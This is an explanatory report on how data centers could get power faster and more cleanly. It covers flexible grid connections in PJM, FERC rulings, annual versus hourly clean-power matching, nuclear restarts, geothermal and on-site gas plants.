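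The saving of three to five years comes mostly from subtracting the time to build a data center from the time to expand the grid. The authors assumed two years to build a data center and its on-site equipment, five to add new capacity and up to seven for major transmission work. They based the transmission figure on conversations with utilities and developers, and they acknowledge that real projects take from two to ten years. Atkinson told St. John that a flexible data center could open in two or three years. If it took three, the saving would fall to two to four years.

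Six sites are also too few to represent PJM, as the authors acknowledge. Jenkins told Roberts that a data center at some locations might have to cut back half the time, and that developers should avoid those locations. But they can't easily do so, because utilities seldom publish how much spare capacity their lines have from hour to hour.

An appendix test that added 700 megawatts of data centers at each of the six sites at once was less encouraging than the headline results. The hours affected by transmission limits rose to as many as 166 a year, or 1.9%, and unserved energy at the worst site was almost 11 times as high as in the single-site tests. The team changed both the number and the size of the data centers, so the test can't separate the two effects. It suggests, though, that the first flexible data centers in an area would use up spare room on the grid that later ones would need.

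Another test suggests that utilities could remove some of the limits. Most lines have fixed ratings based on cautious weather assumptions, but they can carry more in cold or windy weather. With ratings that adjust to the weather, neither Koala nor Hare had any transmission limits at 500 megawatts.

### How much the wider grid could gain

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the 22 largest US grid areas could take on 76 to 126 gigawatts of new demand if that demand could be cut back by 0.25% to 1% over the year. PJM alone could take about 18 gigawatts with a 0.5% cutback. The upper end of the national range exceeds the 100 gigawatts of growth that Jenkins expects by 2030.

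Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail*, note that the Duke estimate leaves out transmission limits and the time plants need to start up or change output. The estimate is therefore better read as an upper bound on the demand existing plants could serve than as the number of data centers utilities could connect. The December study models transmission lines, but only around six sites.

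Khanal and colleagues modeled PJM and South Korea to see whether flexibility is worth the same on different grids. They assumed 30% of data center demand was firm, 50% could move to another time or place, and 20% could be interrupted. In PJM, this flexibility cut total annual system costs by 6% in 2028 and 19% in 2038. In South Korea, the savings were 0.3% and 1.2%.

The savings also came from different sources, with data centers in Korea shifting work into sunny midday hours and those in PJM mostly moving it between regions, chiefly out of Virginia and into northern Illinois by 2038. When the researchers cut the time allowed to make up postponed work from 24 hours to four, PJM's costs rose by less than 0.02%. About two-thirds of PJM's 2038 savings came from lower costs for meeting state clean energy rules and reliability requirements, so those savings could shrink if the rules changed.

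These results support Jenkins's view that flexibility has value in PJM, but they suggest that his study left out much of that value. A connection agreement for one site rewards the owner for cutting demand there, not for moving the work to Illinois. Khanal and colleagues also found that models overstate the value of interruptible demand if they ignore limits on how deeply, how long and how often a data center can cut back.

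### Whether computing can flex

A data center can have a flexible connection without slowing its computers if it has enough batteries or generators. It needs less of this equipment if its computing can flex. At Koala, flexible computing alone could have met every transmission limit, though with no margin for error.

Atkinson, who worked on reliability at Google, told Roberts that the company can move all of a data center's work elsewhere within a couple of seconds. Google developed this ability so that it could survive failures. Meta can do this to some extent. Microsoft and Amazon find it harder because they have often promised cloud customers particular servers in a particular building. Some customers also need to list a specific machine in their accounts so that they can depreciate it. Jenkins said that many jobs don't need near-perfect reliability and that their owners would accept a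 few hours of interruption a year for a lower price. Cloud companies already sell this kind of service, but customers who moved old office systems to the cloud often can't use it without rebuilding those systems.

Khanal and colleagues describe field trials in which data centers cut their power by 10% to 40% for hours and responded to emergency signals within tens of seconds, while protecting priority jobs. In another trial, an operator moved some of the processing of live AI requests from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak, with almost no change in response times. These trials make the December study's assumption of a 25% cut look reasonable, but they are weaker evidence that a company whose customers have contracts for fixed servers could make such a cut.

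### What regulators have adopted

Texas has gone furthest in requiring large customers to cut back their power use. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, makes them install equipment for remote disconnection and reduce demand in grid emergencies. The law doesn't by itself give them a faster connection in return. In March 2026 Atkinson said the state's grid operator was still working on rules for considering a customer's flexibility when deciding whether to connect it.

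In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create new transmission services for customers willing to limit how much they draw from the grid. The services are for data centers and factories physically connected to a power plant, according to the National Law Review. One has no charge for generation capacity because PJM doesn't have to plan capacity for it, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. St. John reported that another, an interim service, closely resembles the conditional firm service in the December study. FERC set terms for the services in June 2026 but told PJM to revise its rules further, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

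RTO Insider reported that PJM's board had a broader plan to make large customers either bring their own capacity or cut back when PJM asked. FERC rejected most of it on October 9, 2026, including its interim service and its rules on bringing new capacity. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The decision was a setback for Jenkins's proposal in the market his team modeled, but it doesn't rule out a voluntary version, in which a data center accepts limits in exchange for opening earlier.

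In June, FERC also ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones, and to consider services for flexible demand, according to White & Case. The operators filed proposals on November 16. PJM's proposal would study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). This could shorten the paperwork, but a data center that needs firm service would still have to wait for any new lines and plants needed to supply it.

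## Which power plants would supply the data centers

A flexible data center still draws on the grid in almost every hour. Even at Hare, the most constrained site in the December 2025 study, the on-site gas generators would produce only about 4,000 megawatt-hours a year if they ran through all 67 affected hours. That is roughly 0.1% of the annual consumption of a 500-megawatt site averaging 80% of its maximum draw. The data center's emissions therefore depend almost entirely on which plants supply the grid the rest of the time.

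Jenkins told Roberts that the plants with spare output in those hours are mostly inefficient coal and gas plants, which sit idle because other plants cost less to run. Unless data centers contract for new clean energy, he said, these plants will ramp up to serve them. He therefore wants both flexibility and new clean supply. But the December proposal calls only for capacity from data centers, and Jenkins agreed when Roberts suggested that it left out the word "clean" to allow for gas.

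### What flexible data centers do to emissions

*Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025), an MIT working paper, uses GenX to model the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the western grid in 2030. In the model, inflexible data centers draw constant power, and flexible ones can shift up to a fifth of their demand by 1 to 24 hours at no cost.

Data-center growth alone raised annual carbon dioxide emissions by 47 million metric tons in the Mid-Atlantic (20%), 55 million in Texas (58%) and 46 million in the West (24%). These increases support Jenkins's claim about which plants respond to new demand.

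Letting data centers shift work to other hours cut total costs in all three regions, by up to 5% in Texas. It cut emissions by up to 40% in Texas but raised them by up to 3% in the other two regions. Moving work out of peak hours flattens the demand left over after wind and solar, and steady demand suits coal plants, which are cheap to run but slow to change their output. In the Mid-Atlantic, the average coal plant went from running at 50% of its capacity to 59%, even though some coal plants closed. In Texas, wind and solar supplied 54% of generation and most of the power for the shifted work, which made new wind farms more profitable. When Knittel and colleagues assumed that wind and solar cost 30% more, the two sources' share of Texas generation fell to 21%, and shifting work then raised emissions there by up to 5%.

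A 3% rise in the Mid-Atlantic is about 8 million tons, much less than the 47 million from the growth itself. It is also a poor prediction of what Jenkins's proposal would do, because Knittel and colleagues modeled data centers that shift work every day. A flexible grid connection reduces demand for only a few dozen hours a year, which would barely change how coal plants run. The larger risk is that his proposal lets data centers open years earlier, before anyone has built clean plants to supply them.

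### Annual and hourly matching

Many companies say they run on clean power because they buy enough of it over a year to equal their total electricity use, which is called annual matching. For example, a data center that draws 100 megawatts day and night would meet this standard if its owner contracted for the output of a solar farm that produces 200 megawatts for 12 hours a day.

| Megawatt-hours | Day | Night | Total |
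|---|---|---|---|
| Data center demand | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Contracted solar | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Solar used as it is generated | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

The owner can claim 100% clean power under annual matching but only 50% under hourly matching, which doesn't let the daytime surplus offset the power the data center draws from the grid at night.

Riepin, Brown and Zavala (2024), in *Spatio-temporal load shifting for truly clean computing*, give the condition for hourly matching in a form equivalent to this:

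*contracted clean generation + storage discharge − storage charging − excess + (clean share of grid power × grid imports) ≥ x × demand*

Here *x* is the share of demand the buyer has promised to match. Both sides are totals for the year, but the buyer subtracts any excess hour by hour, so a surplus at noon doesn't count toward demand at midnight. If *x* is 100%, the buyer can't import any fossil power in any hour. The ZERO Lab's version is stricter at lower targets because it counts only contracted supply. If the grid in the example is 40% clean at night, Riepin and colleagues would credit the data center with another 480 megawatt-hours, raising its score to 70%, while the ZERO Lab's score would stay at 50%.

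A battery that stores the daytime surplus and loses 15% of it would raise the score to 92.5% without any credit for grid power. But on a dark winter day when the solar farm produces a quarter of its usual output, the data center would be 1,800 megawatt-hours short, with no surplus to charge the battery. The last few percent are expensive because the buyer needs either far more solar panels and storage or a clean plant that runs in any weather.

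### The ZERO Lab's results

*System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, a September 2023 working paper that Jenkins wrote with Xu, Ricks and others, compared these methods on the western US grid in 2030. In the main cases, 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand took part, either in California or in Wyoming and Colorado. Buyers could contract only with new plants in their own region. The peer-reviewed version came out in January 2024.

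| Extra cost to the buyer | California | Wyoming and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Annual matching, per megawatt-hour | $0–4 | $0 |
| 84% hourly matching, per megawatt-hour | $8 | about $1 |
| 100% hourly matching, per megawatt-hour | up to $27 | $6–15 |
| Hourly matching, per ton of carbon dioxide avoided | $60–80 | $20–40 |

Annual matching had almost no effect on emissions. Federal tax credits had made wind and solar profitable without voluntary buyers, and developers kept building until low prices in sunny or windy hours made the next project unprofitable. When a company contracted for a new solar farm, that farm lowered midday prices, so another developer built less.

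In California, 100% hourly matching cut emissions by more than the roughly 0.25 tons per megawatt-hour that would have been saved if the buyers had used no electricity. In Wyoming and Colorado, it cut them by at least 0.2 tons, while removing the demand would have cut them by more than 0.4. California buyers mostly chose solar and batteries, with some wind and geothermal, and buyers in Wyoming and Colorado chose wind and solar. As the target approached 100%, the model added long-duration storage, gas plants with carbon capture, and plants burning zero-carbon fuel, where available. These technologies lowered the extra cost of 100% matching in California by about a fifth.

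A premium of $27 per megawatt-hour would cost a one-gigawatt data center at 80% average use about $189 million a year, or 2.4% of the $8 billion in annual revenue assumed in the December study. A company in a hurry could afford that, but the true premium may be higher, because the model pools all the buyers' purchases and assumes they have perfect foresight. *System Effects of Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2025) also found that hourly matching with new local supply could cut emissions most, but its premiums ranged from $1 to $130 across US regions. Data centers can reduce the cost by moving computing between sites or hours. In a European model, Riepin and colleagues found that each percentage point of demand that could be moved saved about €1.29 per megawatt-hour.

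Hourly matching also has a loophole. When Xu and colleagues let buyers in Wyoming and Colorado sell unlimited surplus power, those in the 10% case bought more than five times the energy they used, nearly all of it wind. They bought so much that even the small output on calm days met the target. The purchases mostly displaced wind farms that others would have built, and nearly all the emissions savings disappeared.

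The finding about annual matching is now less certain because the researchers assumed the 2022 tax credits, which Congress cut in 2025. They said in written answers for ESIG's 2023 webinar *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* that they had not tested in depth how higher clean energy costs would change the result. In their base case, plants that qualified under state clean energy rules supplied 43% of western demand, more than the roughly 34% the rules required. If developers now build fewer wind and solar farms on their own, a company's annual contract is more likely to add one.

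### Buying where it cuts most emissions

Amazon, Meta and other companies prefer to count emissions instead of megawatt-hours. The Emissions First Partnership's *Scope 2 Proposal* argues that a new renewable plant in California or Texas sometimes replaces the output of another, while states with dirtier grids, such as West Virginia and Kentucky, get too little investment. A solar farm that displaces coal saves roughly a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, more than twice what it saves by displacing gas. Hank He, who has published research on the method, told the podcast Climate Positive (2023) that it was the cheapest and most effective strategy he had compared.

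Jenkins and his co-authors reply that this method measures the wrong thing. It credits a solar farm with avoiding the emissions of whichever plant would reduce its output at that moment, and it assumes the set of power plants stays fixed. When their model let other developers respond, buying clean power this way had almost no effect on emissions at the participation rates in the main cases.

However, their test left out the method's main advantage because it made buyers stay in their own region. The Wyoming and Colorado results partly answer this objection, since new wind farms there displaced other wind farms even though the grid burns a lot of coal. The method therefore needs both a dirty grid and a purchase that pays for a plant nobody else would have built. West Virginia may meet the second condition, but the model covered only the West.

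The rival view is also stronger where the law requires a high share of clean power. With a binding 80% requirement across the western grid, counting emissions cost $10–60 per ton of emissions avoided, compared with $20–100 for hourly matching. Annual matching was cheapest, at $10–40.

Both sides have commercial interests. Google, which has a goal of hourly matching, funded the ZERO Lab study, though the authors kept editorial control. McDonnell (2025) reported in *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint* that Amazon and Meta were lining up against Google over the GHG Protocol, the standard companies use to report emissions. Its proposed revision would require hourly matching. The consultation on the revision received nearly 1,100 responses (GHG Protocol, 2026). In August, WattTime (2026), which provides emissions data, complained that the proposal doesn't require companies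 to buy from new plants. This is a serious gap if the aim is to cut emissions, because the ZERO Lab's results apply only to new supply. A data center could satisfy an hourly rule by contracting with a forty-year-old reactor, and emissions might not fall.

### Existing and new nuclear plants

Xu and colleagues excluded existing plants from their main analysis because buying power that a plant would have generated anyway doesn't reduce emissions. They noted an exception for a plant that would close without the contract. This reasoning favors nuclear deals for restarts, upgrades and new reactors over contracts with plants already running.

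Microsoft's deal to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, easily passes this test. The contract covers about 830 megawatts for 20 years at roughly $100 per megawatt-hour, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Data Center Project Tracker* (2026). In May, the tracker listed the restart for mid-2028, whereas Hall (2025) had reported a target of 2027.

Meta's January 2026 agreement with the power company Vistra is mostly for existing supply. Meta would buy 2,176 megawatts from two operating plants in Ohio and 433 megawatts from upgrades there and in Pennsylvania (Vistra, 2026), so about 17% of the total is new. The first existing plant was due to begin deliveries in December 2026, with the upgrades to follow later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. The plants look unlikely to close even without Meta, because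 capacity prices have risen so much since 2020. Vistra argues that they were heading for retirement as recently as that year, but PJM had surplus power then.

The same doubt applies to Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which Power Magazine reported would deliver 840 to 1,200 megawatts by 2029. NRDC's *Data Centers Gobbling Up Existing Nukes Threatens Grid Decarb Goals* objected to an earlier version of the deal because other customers would have to replace the diverted power, partly with gas. A defender of that deal told Canary Media that no other zero-carbon source of that size was available to Amazon that year. That may be true, but it doesn't address the emissions from replacing the diverted power.

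New reactors would add supply, but too late to meet the growth Jenkins expects by 2030. Meta has also agreed to support projects by the reactor developers TerraPower and Oklo. Together with the Vistra contracts, these projects could provide up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*.

### Advanced geothermal power

Conventional geothermal plants need natural reservoirs of hot water. In newer designs, developers drill into hot dry rock and either fracture it so that water can flow through or circulate water in a sealed loop. These newer plants produce clean firm power, which suits a data center that runs all night.

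Rives (2026) reported in April that the geothermal developer Fervo expected its 500-megawatt Utah plant to start producing power in late 2026. XGS Energy plans 150 megawatts in New Mexico by 2030 under a deal with Meta and the local utility. Geothermal contracts in the West cost $100 to $120 per megawatt-hour, compared with $30 to $50 for solar. Buyers pay more because geothermal plants also run when solar panels don't. Rives cited a Clean Air Task Force report that draws on Princeton research to argue that one gigawatt of clean firm capacity can replace five gigawatts of renewables and storage. Jenkins has advised the task force.

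His lab has also modeled geothermal plants that vary their output. When power is cheap, the operator keeps pumping water underground but draws less out, so pressure builds in the rock. When power is scarce, the operator releases the stored water and generates more. The lab found that this flexibility made geothermal more valuable to a low-carbon grid, because the plants could generate less at midday, when solar is plentiful, and more at night. The two projects are evidence that technology companies will pay for early plants, but at current prices they are weaker evidence that geothermal can supply tens of gigawatts by 2030.

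### Gas plants on the data center's site

Most developers in a hurry have turned to gas. In March 2026 Jenkins told Roberts that the energy information company Halcyon was tracking 85 gigawatts of planned US gas plants. A fast-growing share of that capacity was behind the meter, meaning it would supply a data center without going through the public grid.

His main example was xAI's Colossus site near Memphis, parts of which are in Mississippi. The company trucked in more than a dozen gas turbines and ran them almost nonstop, although they were meant to be temporary. According to Jenkins, xAI first argued that air pollution rules didn't cover mobile generators. The Environmental Protection Agency disagreed but did not enforce the rules. The company then sought approval for more than 20 permanent generators, which residents opposed at a public meeting in February.

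Jenkins said he doubted that many projects like this would "actually pan out as intended." Atkinson explained on the same podcast that an isolated site needs enough spare generators to survive a breakdown, and that its owner is exposed to gas prices and delivery problems. She also doubted that on-site plants were quick to build. A one-gigawatt data center at 80% average use would emit about 2.6 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if powered by efficient combined-cycle plants, and about 3.7 million if powered by simple turbines that burn 40% more gas.

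But xAI is also the developers' best evidence for building on-site gas plants. By Jenkins's account, it was the first company to reach about a gigawatt of computing for training AI, and it did so by not waiting for the grid. Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, told Heatmap in February 2026 that many on-site gas deals were complete or in progress. He said that because large turbines were scarce, developers were using small engines and other equipment, with batteries for reliability, and that almost all of them planned to connect to the grid eventually. The plants therefore let developers start earning money sooner and keep control of the schedule.

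Freed and Jenkins disagree less than they seem to. Freed also said that matching the grid's reliability on site is extremely complicated, and he guessed that only about 10% of all proposed data center campuses would be fully built. If by "as intended" Jenkins means operating without the grid for decades, he is probably right, since few developers intend that. If he means that on-site gas won't get data centers running early, xAI is a counterexample, though other companies may not be able to do the same if regulators enforce pollution rules.

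### Wind, solar and storage portfolios

As an alternative to on-site gas, Jenkins proposes a portfolio of wind, solar, batteries and flexible demand spread across the regional grid, and Firma Power sells such portfolios. He told Roberts that a well-chosen mix could provide all the accredited capacity a data center needs, plus whatever share of its hourly energy the customer wants. He said hundreds of gigawatts of suitable projects were already in interconnection queues and could be ready between 2028 and 2030. Some developers build solar and storage beside the data center instead, but he thinks this works only in places with enough land and good resources, such as West Texas. Google has bought Intersect Power, which develops such sites.

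A portfolio can meet a data center's capacity needs and still leave it dependent on fossil power at night. The December study's plan for one 500-megawatt site includes 2,000 megawatts of solar. If those panels average 20% of their rated output, they would generate about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, almost exactly what the data center uses. The solar alone would therefore satisfy annual matching, but without much more storage it would cover less than half of demand hour by hour. The buyer would have to add wind, batteries or clean firm power to cover more.

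Replacing the on-site gas generators with batteries would also cost more. Atkinson put the difference at "another billion or two dollars" and said opening early would still pay for it. If her figure applies to a single site, it could exceed the study's lowest estimate of the net gain ($0.9 billion), but not its highest ($4.3 billion).

Freed said most developers building quickly with gas saw renewables as a complication. Utilities can also be an obstacle, because even if a grid operator accredits a portfolio's capacity, the local transmission owner doesn't have to accept it as a solution to an overloaded line. Jenkins said some utilities welcome such portfolios, while others trust only gas plants.
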